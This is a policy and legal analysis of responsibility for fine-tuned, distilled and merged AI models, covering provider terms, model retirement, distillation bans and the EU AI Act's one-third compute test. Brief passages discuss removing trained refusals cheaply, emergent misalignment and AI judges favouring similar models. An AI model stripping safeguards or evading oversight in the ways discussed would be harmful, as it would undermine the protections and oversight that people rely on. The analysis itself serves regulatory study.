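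The customer remains responsible for the training data. OpenAI agrees to cover API customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. But OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, withdraw that protection if the customer disabled or ignored the safety features, or had no right to use the fine-tuning files that produced the output. If Birch had copied its 5,000 letters from a rival's website, Birch would bear the cost of a claim, even though OpenAI ran the training.

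The services agreement fits fine-tuning less well where it excludes infringement claims that arise from modification of the services "by any party other than OpenAI". Birch chose the data and ordered the training, but OpenAI carried it out, so each could argue that the other had modified the model.

### When the provider retires the base model

OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model when it shuts down the base model. It is due to shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the remaining GPT-4o models on 14 January 2027. Customers can start fine-tuning jobs on these models until 6 January, but a job started that day will leave only about a week to use the result. OpenAI may be able to sell some customers dedicated capacity for longer.

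OpenAI announced these shutdowns on 14 October, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires less. It has not said why the shorter period applies here. Birch would have three months to choose a new base model, retrain it on the letters and repeat every test.

AWS retires models more gradually. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, a model normally spends at least six months in a "Legacy" state before AWS retires it. Customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs during that time, but they can deploy models they have already fine-tuned. They may lose access after 15 days without use, and the price may rise after the first three months. For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of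 either six months or 45 days, depending on the model. When the period ends, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider.

Retirement removes old derivatives from use, including any with undiscovered faults. No comparable process removes open-weight derivatives, and some will still be running years after the base model's developers have stopped testing it. But retirement also removes models that work well and have passed careful tests. A clinic or court that has spent a year validating a tuned model may have good reason to prefer an open-weight one, which it can keep unchanged for as long as it likes.

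### When a cloud company hosts another firm's model

Customers often use closed models through a cloud company that did not develop them. Google's platform offers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Meta's Muse Wonder, and AWS offers OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports that the two companies revised their contract, including its terms on OpenAI's API, in April 2026.

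These arrangements divide between two companies the work that OpenAI does alone on its own platform. The developer knows the model's weaknesses, while the cloud company runs the machines and has the account records. The developer may see little of the customer's fine-tuning. In its 2024 announcement, *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic told customers that their training data would stay within their AWS environment. It also said that its tuning technique preserved the model's low risk of harmful outputs.

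That arrangement protects confidential data, which matters to a firm whose letters contain tenants' names and debts. It also meant that Anthropic could not count on reading the data to find out why a derivative behaved badly, so it had to rely on the design of the training method and on whatever AWS checked or passed on.

According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the model was a third-party product, billed through AWS Marketplace under Anthropic's name and subject to a separate user licence. The customer, Birch, would therefore have had to comply with both AWS's terms for the service and the licence for the model, and a use that one allowed could still breach the other.

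The parties also have to settle who can withdraw a model. AWS normally sets its own retirement dates for models on Bedrock, which can differ from the developer's. GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception and follows OpenAI's schedule, including OpenAI's right to shorten the notice period for safety reasons. This is safer when a developer discovers a serious fault, because a decision to withdraw the model applies on both platforms. Under separate schedules, customers could keep using a model, and versions tuned from it, through a cloud company after the developer had withdrawn it from its own API.

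### Services that fine-tune open-weight models

Cloud companies also fine-tune models that anyone can download. In February 2026 AWS extended reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock to open-weight models from OpenAI and Qwen. By August the supported models were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. The service accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's fine-tuning API, so a customer who loses access to OpenAI's service can move to an OpenAI open-weight model with fairly few software changes.

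*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (AWS, 2026) lists the open-weight models that SageMaker, another AWS service, added in March 2026, including gpt-oss-120b and a DeepSeek model distilled onto Llama weights. A customer who tunes the DeepSeek model has to follow both AWS's terms and the Llama licence. The Apache licence for gpt-oss forbids no uses, so AWS's terms may be the only ones that restrict what a customer does with that model.

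A host can reject training data, test the fine-tuned model or close an account even where the model's licence permits everything the customer wants to do. But these controls constrain a customer only while it needs the host. If AWS refused Birch's job on gpt-oss-20b, Birch could download the same base model and train it on rented machines. A firm that Google turned away could not do this with Gemini 3.8 Flash, because the model's weights are not available to download.

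Retirement also affects these models differently. AWS removed Meta's Llama 3.2 language models from Bedrock on 7 July 2026, but anyone who had the weights could keep running them. Customers can keep using their tuned version only if they have a copy of it, so the right to export the new weights is worth checking before training begins.

### Distillation and bans on competing models

A customer who cannot download a closed model's weights can still save its answers and train another model on them. Suppose Birch has its tuned closed model write 50,000 tenancy letters and uses them to fine-tune an open-weight model. If the provider then closes Birch's account, the new model will keep working, because its weights are on Birch's own machines and its requests never reach the provider. Birch can also publish the new model.

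Providers encourage distillation that stays on their platforms. OpenAI's guide explains how to collect good answers from a larger model such as GPT-4.1 and train GPT-4.1 mini on them, which makes the task cheaper to run. The smaller model then goes through the same safety tests as any other tuned model. Google also offers distillation onto downloadable models, as described in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

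OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, with two exceptions. Customers may tune models within OpenAI's own services, and they may develop models that mainly classify or organise data if they do not distribute or sell them. Anthropic's commercial terms and Google's terms for the Gemini API contained similar bans in 2025. These bans restrict the customer and attach no conditions to the student model, unlike the licence definitions that treat some student models as derivatives.

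OpenAI's agreement does not define "compete", and the company sells models that can do almost any kind of writing, including the tenancy letters a student model would draft. Birch could argue that a specialised tool for housing lawyers serves a different market, but a cautious firm would ask OpenAI for permission first.

The agreement normally excludes claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but not when a customer breaks one of its listed restrictions, which include this ban. Liability is still generally capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, which OpenAI would probably allege against a company that had distilled its models on purpose. Most disputes must go to arbitration, but OpenAI can ask a court for an order to stop abuse of its services.

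None of this applies to Cedar if it downloads the student model from Birch, because Cedar has no contract with the provider and the model contains none of the provider's weights.

### The 2026 disputes over large-scale distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

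A provider making such an accusation can use account records to show that someone collected answers in bulk and disguised their identity. The records are weaker evidence of what the answers contributed to a finished model, because the provider does not see how that model was trained. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to their contribution. A total of 150,000 exchanges is tiny beside the text used to train a large model from scratch, but OpenAI sees improvements from fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples. A modest number of well-chosen answers could teach a model a good deal about one task and very little about others.

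Anthropic responded by introducing systems to detect suspicious patterns of use, tightening checks on some kinds of account, and sharing technical information with other AI companies and cloud providers. Sharing matters because a customer banned from one service may reach the same model through another. These measures can make future collection slower and more expensive, but they don't affect answers already collected or student models already trained.

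### The case against the bans

Developers defend the bans on cost and safety grounds. Training a leading model is expensive, and a competitor that copies its behaviour avoids part of the expense. Anthropic argued in February that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because whoever trains the new model can leave the original's refusals out of the training data.

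The wording of the bans fits the commercial argument much better than the safety one. Developing a student model that competes with OpenAI breaches the agreement, even if the developer has tested it thoroughly and added strong safeguards. Developing a dangerous student model that does not compete is a breach only if it violates another term, such as the requirement that customers follow the usage policies. If safety were the main purpose, the condition would concern what the model can do and how its developer tested it.

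The bans can also obstruct useful work. Suppose a charity uses a closed model's answers to train a classifier that recognises fraudulent letters to tenants. The charity may use the classifier, but OpenAI's exception no longer applies once the charity gives copies to others. It would then have to argue that the classifier does not compete with OpenAI's products, which include a moderation tool. The agreement has no exception for research, so a university would face the same uncertainty if it distilled a small model to study how refusals pass from teacher to student and published the model so that others could check the results.

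Henderson and Lemley's worry about private terms applies to these clauses. Many developers have themselves used web pages against the owners' wishes. This also weakens their moral claim to control what others learn from their models, though it does not excuse a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names.

A provider could answer much of the objection with a narrower rule. It already reviews fine-tuning data and tests the results, so it could also approve research projects that distil its models if the researchers agree to test the student model and publish the findings. People who use false accounts would ignore this rule, as they do the present one, but the university and the charity would know what they were allowed to do.

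## When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The EU AI Act can impose duties on modifiers who have never accepted a developer's terms. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's current wording, which also covers companies outside Europe that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The Act's duties for these models fall on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Birch puts its own name on a model that is mostly Alder's work, so EU law needs a test for whether Birch is also a provider.

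The AI Act does not set a test for when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Recital 97 only notes that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". The European Commission provides a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025). The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

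The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of training compute) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute went into it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, which brings further duties.

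The Act covers a model only when someone supplies it, for payment or free, in the course of a commercial activity. Cedar, a hobbyist with nothing to sell, may therefore have no duties under these rules, however much it changes a model.

### The one-third test

The Commission considers a modifier to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because these are hard to measure, the Commission uses compute as an indicator. A modifier counts as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

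The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes about ten times as much compute on a model ten times as large. A fixed threshold would cover light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the Commission's final text with its earlier draft and notes that the final text expressly limits the test to outsiders. If the original provider changes a model after the main training run begins, or has someone else change it on its behalf, the result still counts as the same model. Alder could double the compute used to train its own model without creating a new one, though it would have to keep its documentation up to date.

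It is less clear whether a modifier below the one-third threshold could ever be a provider. The guidelines call the test "indicative" and provide for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could in principle pursue a firm that made a model far more dangerous with little compute. But in a public summary, the Commission says modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed one third. A firm below that level therefore has good grounds to assume it is not a provider.

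### A worked example

For many language models, the Commission accepts the estimate

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of weights and D the number of tokens used in training. Suppose Alder also publishes a larger model, with 70 billion weights, that it trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

so the threshold for a modifier is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If Birch fine-tunes all the weights on 50 million tokens, it uses

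6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

That is one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The guidelines also give a formula based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and rate of use. Under the Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, half of which is used), 32 chips would finish Birch's job in about 22 minutes but would need more than four years to reach the threshold.

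When a modifier trains every weight and keeps the model the same size, P appears in both calculations and cancels out. The modifier then meets the test if it trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Alder's model, the threshold is five trillion tokens.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute went into training the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The table shows what this means for a model with 70 billion weights.

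| Case | Compute in FLOP | Tokens of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's job | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 50 million |
| Fallback threshold, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| One-third threshold, original compute known | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
| Fallback threshold, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion |

For Alder's model, the fallback threshold is one sixty-third of the ordinary threshold. Birch would still be below the fallback by a factor of nearly 1,600, but a company that trained the model on 100 billion tokens of legal text would be a provider under the fallback and not under the ordinary threshold. The two thresholds also differ for systemic-risk models. If the original model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the ordinary threshold is ten times the fallback.

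Modifiers can therefore take on duties because a developer has not disclosed its model's training compute, which gives them a reason to estimate it themselves. They can often do this for open-weight models, since anyone can count the weights and many developers publish the number of training tokens. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in such estimates.

Customers who fine-tune a closed model usually know neither number. But the Commission suggests that when they fine-tune through an API, who is modifying the model may depend partly on who controls the weights. If a company such as OpenAI runs the training and keeps the tuned model, that model may count as the company's own further development, in which case Birch's compute would not matter.

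### Composer 2, merges and chains of modifiers

The Commission accepted in 2025 that few modifications would exceed the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute, and called the test "primarily forward-looking". Cursor's Composer 2 appears to exceed it. Cursor says the base model, Kimi K2.5, accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute. Cursor's own training therefore took about three times as much compute as the original model, or nine times the threshold. Under the guidelines, that would make Cursor the provider of Composer 2 in the EU.

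For a model without systemic risk, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts. Cursor used reinforcement learning, in which much of the compute goes to generating practice attempts, and it is unclear from the guidelines whether these attempts contribute directly. Cursor's margin is wide enough that this may not affect whether it counts as a provider.

Training an adapter instead of fully fine-tuning a model gives the modifier little advantage under the test. Although the adapter's file may be tiny, training it takes roughly two-thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning on the same data, because the data must still run through the whole base model. A firm that only quantises a model stays far below the threshold, because quantisation involves no further training.

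In distillation, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher model. If Birch trains a student model from random weights, it has developed its own model, and is the provider if that model is general-purpose. If Birch starts from Alder's model, it compares its own training compute with Alder's.

The one-third test is hard to apply to merged models. Averaging two sets of weights takes almost no compute, so Cedar would stay far below one third if only new compute counts. But when the Commission decides whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, it adds up the compute used to train all the weights that went into it. A merger of two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would total 1.2 × 10²⁵. The guidelines do not specify whether the second model's training counts as compute "used for the modification", so it is unclear whether a company that published such a merger would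 be the provider of a systemic-risk model.

Fine-tuning can create a similar gap. If an original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and a modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total is above 10²⁵. But the addition is only 22% of the original, so the modifier is not a provider under the indicative test. The original developer's model also remains below the 10²⁵ limit.

The test also applies to each modifier separately. Turning Llama 2 into Llemma took just over a third as much training compute as Llama 2 itself, but Meta did most of that training when it made Code Llama, and Llemma's developers added only about a tenth of the original amount. If four unrelated firms each added 30% of the original compute in turn, the final model would have had more than twice as much training compute as the original. The guidelines have no rule for adding these contributions together, so each firm could reasonably conclude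 that it was not a provider.

### What a modifier has to do once it is a provider

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to firms that build the model into their products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

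Recital 109 limits these duties for modifiers. In the Commission's reading, the documentation need only describe the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data used to make it. A company that trained Alder's model on six trillion tokens of legal and scientific text would have to account for that text, but not for the 15 trillion tokens Alder used. The company would still need a representative if it had no base in the EU.

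A modifier that stays below the one-third compute threshold has none of these duties. EU law also does not require anyone else to retest an ordinary model after Birch changes it. Removing a model's refusals usually takes far less compute than the threshold, which is one reason critics have proposed other measures.

A modifier takes on more obligations when the original model carries systemic risk. If it exceeds the one-third compute threshold, it becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model, because the Commission presumes that the modified version is at least as capable as the most advanced models. Under Article 55, the modifier must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and explain how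 it estimated its compute.

The same duties can apply when the original model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the legal-text company used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify Alder's model, it would exceed one third of the original's training compute and bring the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵. Composer 2 took about four times as much compute as its base, Kimi K2.5, so it would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP if Kimi K2.5 had taken more than 2.5 × 10²⁴.

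The guidelines limit a modifier's ordinary duties to the modification, but they do not limit the Article 55 duties in this way. This makes sense, because nobody can measure the risk of the added training separately from the model it changed. The modifier would therefore have to evaluate the whole model, possibly without the original developer's test records.

The modifier may argue that its version lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, for example because the extra training narrowed what the model can do. It has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission treats safeguards, even good ones, as a way to manage systemic risk and does not accept them as evidence that the risk is absent.

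When a modification uses less than a third of the original model's training compute, responsibility stays with the original provider. The Commission justifies this threshold partly by arguing that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how larger changes would alter the risk. This implies that the Commission expects the provider of a systemic-risk model to consider smaller changes, such as low-compute fine-tuning that removes refusals.

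### Derived models under the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that don't follow the code have to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, and the Commission warns that these companies may receive more requests for information, including about modifications to their models.

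The Code's safety chapter allows a lighter process for a model that resembles one already assessed. A signatory may compare the new version with a "safe reference model", normally one that has been through the full process with acceptable results. The new version qualifies as similarly safe or safer if it raises no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher on relevant quick capability tests, and has no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards likely to increase the risk. The signatory can then, for example, do without the outside evaluators that the Code otherwise requires.

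This arrangement mainly helps developers with their own variants. The signatory has to know the reference model well, and the Code assumes that it does if it built the model itself. An outside modifier would need detailed information about the original's capabilities and safeguards as well as its weights. A version with its refusals removed would fail the comparison, as would most versions trained heavily to be more capable. The arrangement does not cover a modifier such as Birch, which is not a provider and so has no Article 55 duties.

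### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models do not have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives Meta's Muse Spark series as an example of where this limit matters, since the most advanced models are the most likely to lose the exemption.

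To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's structure and use. The licence must let people obtain, use, modify and pass on the model without payment. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists terms that disqualify a licence, including limits to non-commercial or research use, bans on distribution, and requirements to get another licence above a certain number of users or a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The licence may require credit to the author and include copyleft terms.

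Use restrictions are harder to classify. The Commission says a licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but it accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" restricting uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restrictions must be proportionate and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users. The Commission's position allows more restrictions than the Open Source Definition does.

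A licence that bans using a model to build biological weapons would almost certainly still qualify for the exemption. The ban on medical advice in the CreativeML licences is more doubtful, because it applies however safe the service is. A licence fails if any of the required rights is missing, so the provider could lose the exemption over one excessive prohibition even if the others are reasonable.

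The table applies these criteria to licence terms alone. A provider must also meet the other conditions.

| Licence | Relevant term | Probable effect on the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, MIT and OpenMDW 1.1 | No limits on use | Keeps it |
| Kimi K2.5 | Large commercial users must display the model's name | Probably keeps it, as a form of credit |
| Older Gemma terms and OpenRAIL | List of forbidden uses | Depends on how narrow each prohibition is |
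| Amazon Ergo | Larger hosting businesses need a separate agreement | Probably loses it |
| Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need a separate licence | Loses it |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Non-commercial use only | Loses it |

A modifier can lose the exemption because of licence terms set by the base model's developer. If a company trained a FLUX-based model heavily enough to become a provider, it would have to keep the non-commercial restriction and would therefore have to document its modification in full. If the base model were Apache-licensed, the company could publish its version under the same licence and be exempt.

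The way a developer distributes a model matters too. The developer may check users' identities for safety reasons, provided it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But the Commission treats collecting personal data as a kind of payment unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and makes no commercial gain. A developer that records email addresses at download might fail that test if it uses them to enforce a licence, and would fail if it adds them to a sales list. It may offer optional paid support.

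### When the original developer excludes the EU

Suppose Alder supplies its model to Dogwood outside the EU, and Dogwood builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU. The Commission regards the model as placed on the EU market when the app is sold there, and Alder is the model's provider even though it never dealt with anyone in the EU. An upstream developer can sometimes pass all of a provider's obligations to the downstream firm, even if that firm has not modified the model.

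Alder can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other firms' products. If Dogwood sells its app in the EU anyway, Dogwood becomes the provider of the model. The one-third test does not apply, and neither does the rule limiting a modifier's duties to its modification, so Dogwood would have to publish a summary of training data that only Alder has seen. If the model carried systemic risk, Dogwood would also have to assess that risk.

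The rule prevents models from reaching Europeans without a responsible provider, but the firm it makes responsible may be unable to carry out a provider's duties. A careful firm would choose another base model, but a small firm that never read Alder's exclusion could take on those duties without knowing it.

The clause on multimodal models in Meta's Llama 4 policy may not exclude the EU market as clearly as the Commission requires. It applies only to people and companies based in the EU, so on its face it would not stop an American company from building one of these models into a product for European customers.

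### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The Act has a separate rule for AI systems, the finished products in which firms use models. Dogwood's housing app is a system, while Alder's set of weights is a model. Article 25 can make a firm the provider of a high-risk system regardless of training compute. The firm then has a provider's responsibilities for that system, but does not become the provider of the model inside it.

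One way to become a provider is to make a "substantial modification" to a system that is already high-risk. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The other way is to give a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

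*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that connects to a general-purpose system through an API and writes a prompt template to rank job applicants from their CVs. The company does no training, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Birch, by contrast, could fine-tune every weight of Alder's model without acquiring any duties if its letter-writing tool served no high-risk purpose.

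Another case concerns a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance and attendance records, and adds analysis of video recordings. CERRE thinks these changes would probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less sure about yearly retraining on recent applications, which may slightly change how the system treats different groups. If the original provider had planned for such retraining in its assessment, the change would not be a substantial modification, so customers need fewer reassessments when the provider defines its assessment broadly.

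The boundary is hardest to draw for general assistants. If a personnel department uses one to summarise CVs but its staff do the ranking themselves, it is unclear whether the assistant becomes a recruitment system. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question. CERRE suggests the guidelines should cover changes to safeguards, such as replacing a filter. Under that approach, removing refusals from a high-risk medical system could require a new assessment, although the same change to a general-purpose model would be far below the one-third threshold.

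Article 25 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk regime but did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 25 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product safety law.

The Omnibus also requires the original provider of a system to give the firm that takes over as provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, to disclose known limitations and failures, and to give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". Amazon's statement that Ergo is not intended for high-risk uses resembles such a notice, but Ergo is a model and the provision concerns systems.

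Suppliers of models must also make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system about the information and help the provider needs. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Taken literally, this rule would require Alder to make an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk product on its downloadable weights, including firms it has never heard of. The Omnibus also makes breaches of either duty punishable by fines.

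### The December 2026 ban on sexual images

Since 2 December 2026, a further provision of the European Union's Omnibus has banned systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A firm may not place a system on the market if such output is its purpose, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

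This divides responsibility between developers and modifiers without measuring compute. If Birch fine-tuned an image model for the purpose and sold it as an app, the ban would apply to Birch, however short the training. The original developer would have a defence if producing the images had required a significant modification, but the Omnibus does not define "significant modification". Training a new adapter may well count as one. Loading an adapter that someone else has published takes only a few clicks and may not count, even though the developer's safeguards are equally useless in both cases.

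The ban covers systems, so a bare file of weights on a public hub may fall outside it. Under the recitals, the developer of an open-source release should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. That would probably mean correcting its own download page and future versions.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A modifier that became a provider by releasing a heavily retrained version today would probably not get that extra time, because its model is new.

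The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

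No action against a downstream modifier has become public, and no court appears to have considered the one-third test. The first case may well come from a complaint. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for general-purpose models, has opened a channel for firms that build products on such a model to report its provider. Dogwood could use this channel if Alder withheld the information that Article 53 requires, but not if Birch failed to document the fine-tuning, because Birch is probably not a provider and owes Dogwood no such information.

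## Other tests for deciding which modifications matter

Someone who trains a general-purpose model to stop refusing requests will almost never become its provider under the European Commission's one-third rule, because this takes so little compute. A company that teaches the same model a dozen new languages may well become one, even if the model is no more dangerous afterwards. Researchers have therefore proposed tests based on how a modified model behaves or what risks it creates. They disagree about whether the modifier or the original developer should be responsible for reducing those risks.

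### The argument over compute

Compute measures the effort put into a modification, but a small effort can have a large effect. Hacker and Holweg point to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones. They conclude that neither the size of the dataset nor the number of changed weights can separate harmless modifications from harmful ones. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. That research also covered tool use and better prompting, and most of the techniques it studied improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

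It also matters whether a modification adds or removes skills. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. Trained refusals are among the easiest things to remove, so a compute threshold is least likely to catch the change that most worries safety regulators.

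Some changes, such as new prompts, filters or document libraries, involve no training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach leading capabilities below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra compute when the model answers. A modifier can also stop training just short of the threshold.

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold lets a firm work out its legal duties before it starts modifying a model. If those duties depended on a test of the finished model, the firm would learn them only after paying for the training. A threshold also tends to cover the firms with the most resources and exempt thousands of small ones.

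Modifiers can easily check how much compute they used, but it is harder for a regulator to do so. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing regimes have no independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report. This matters little for most modifiers because they are far below the threshold. Birch's modification of Alder's larger model used one hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so even a hundredfold error would not change the result. A compute threshold is therefore a good way to spare small modifiers from heavy duties, but falling below it doesn't show that a model is safe.

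### Comparing behaviour before and after

Pacchiardi and colleagues ask how much a model's behaviour must change before the model counts as a new one, and propose measuring the change directly. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

In their preferred method, a tester estimates each model's level in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

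d = Σ |original level − modified level|.

Suppose Alder's model has levels of 5, 4, 6 and 3, and Birch's version has 5, 5, 5 and 3, so the distance between them is 2. If Cedar then trains Birch's version further and reaches 5, 6, 4 and 3, Cedar's model is 2 away from Birch's and 4 from Alder's. Distances add up when successive changes go in the same direction. A regulator that compared every version with the original could therefore detect a large change made by a chain of modifiers, which would go undetected under the one-third rule if each firm stayed below the limit.

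The distance treats a loss of ability like a gain, so a badly damaged model could count as new while posing less risk than before. A capability profile also leaves out what a model tends to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and hence its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave a profile of tendencies to future work.

Their other method compares the two models' answers question by question, using a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to study what happens when one AI model grades or trains another. For multiple-choice questions, the score is

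κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, the chance that both models would pick the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. The other term, c_exp, is the agreement to expect from two unrelated models with the same accuracy as these. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has n options, then

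c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1).

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would. They score 1 if they always choose the same option with complete certainty.

Suppose Alder's model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, Birch's answers 70 correctly, and the two models choose the same option on 75. If the tester gives each chosen answer a probability of 1, c_obs is 0.75 and c_exp is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.58. The score is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.40. A more lightly tuned version that also got 80 right, and matched Alder's model on 95 questions, would score about 0.86.

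A regulator could not treat every score below 1 as evidence that a model has changed. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 70% on every four-option question and divides the rest equally among the other three. If the score is calculated from the full probabilities, the model scores 0 against an exact copy of itself, because the formula does not separate the model's uncertainty from chance. The tester would need to compare the original with itself first, or use only each model's top answer.

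Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, as measured by CAPA, even after accounting for accuracy. Pacchiardi and colleagues take this as evidence that CAPA detects differences that matter in practice. But the finding concerns grading and does not show how far a CAPA score must fall before a fine-tuned model becomes riskier.

The two methods can disagree. A model may give different answers to many individual questions while its overall levels stay the same. Another may answer easier questions exactly as before but do much better on harder ones, which raises its capability level but changes only some of its answers.

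Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because the law concerns models with broad abilities, and because CAPA scores depend heavily on which questions the tester chooses. That dependence could be useful for safety, because a regulator worried about biological weapons could choose biology questions. A broad profile might barely change if a model improved in one dangerous speciality.

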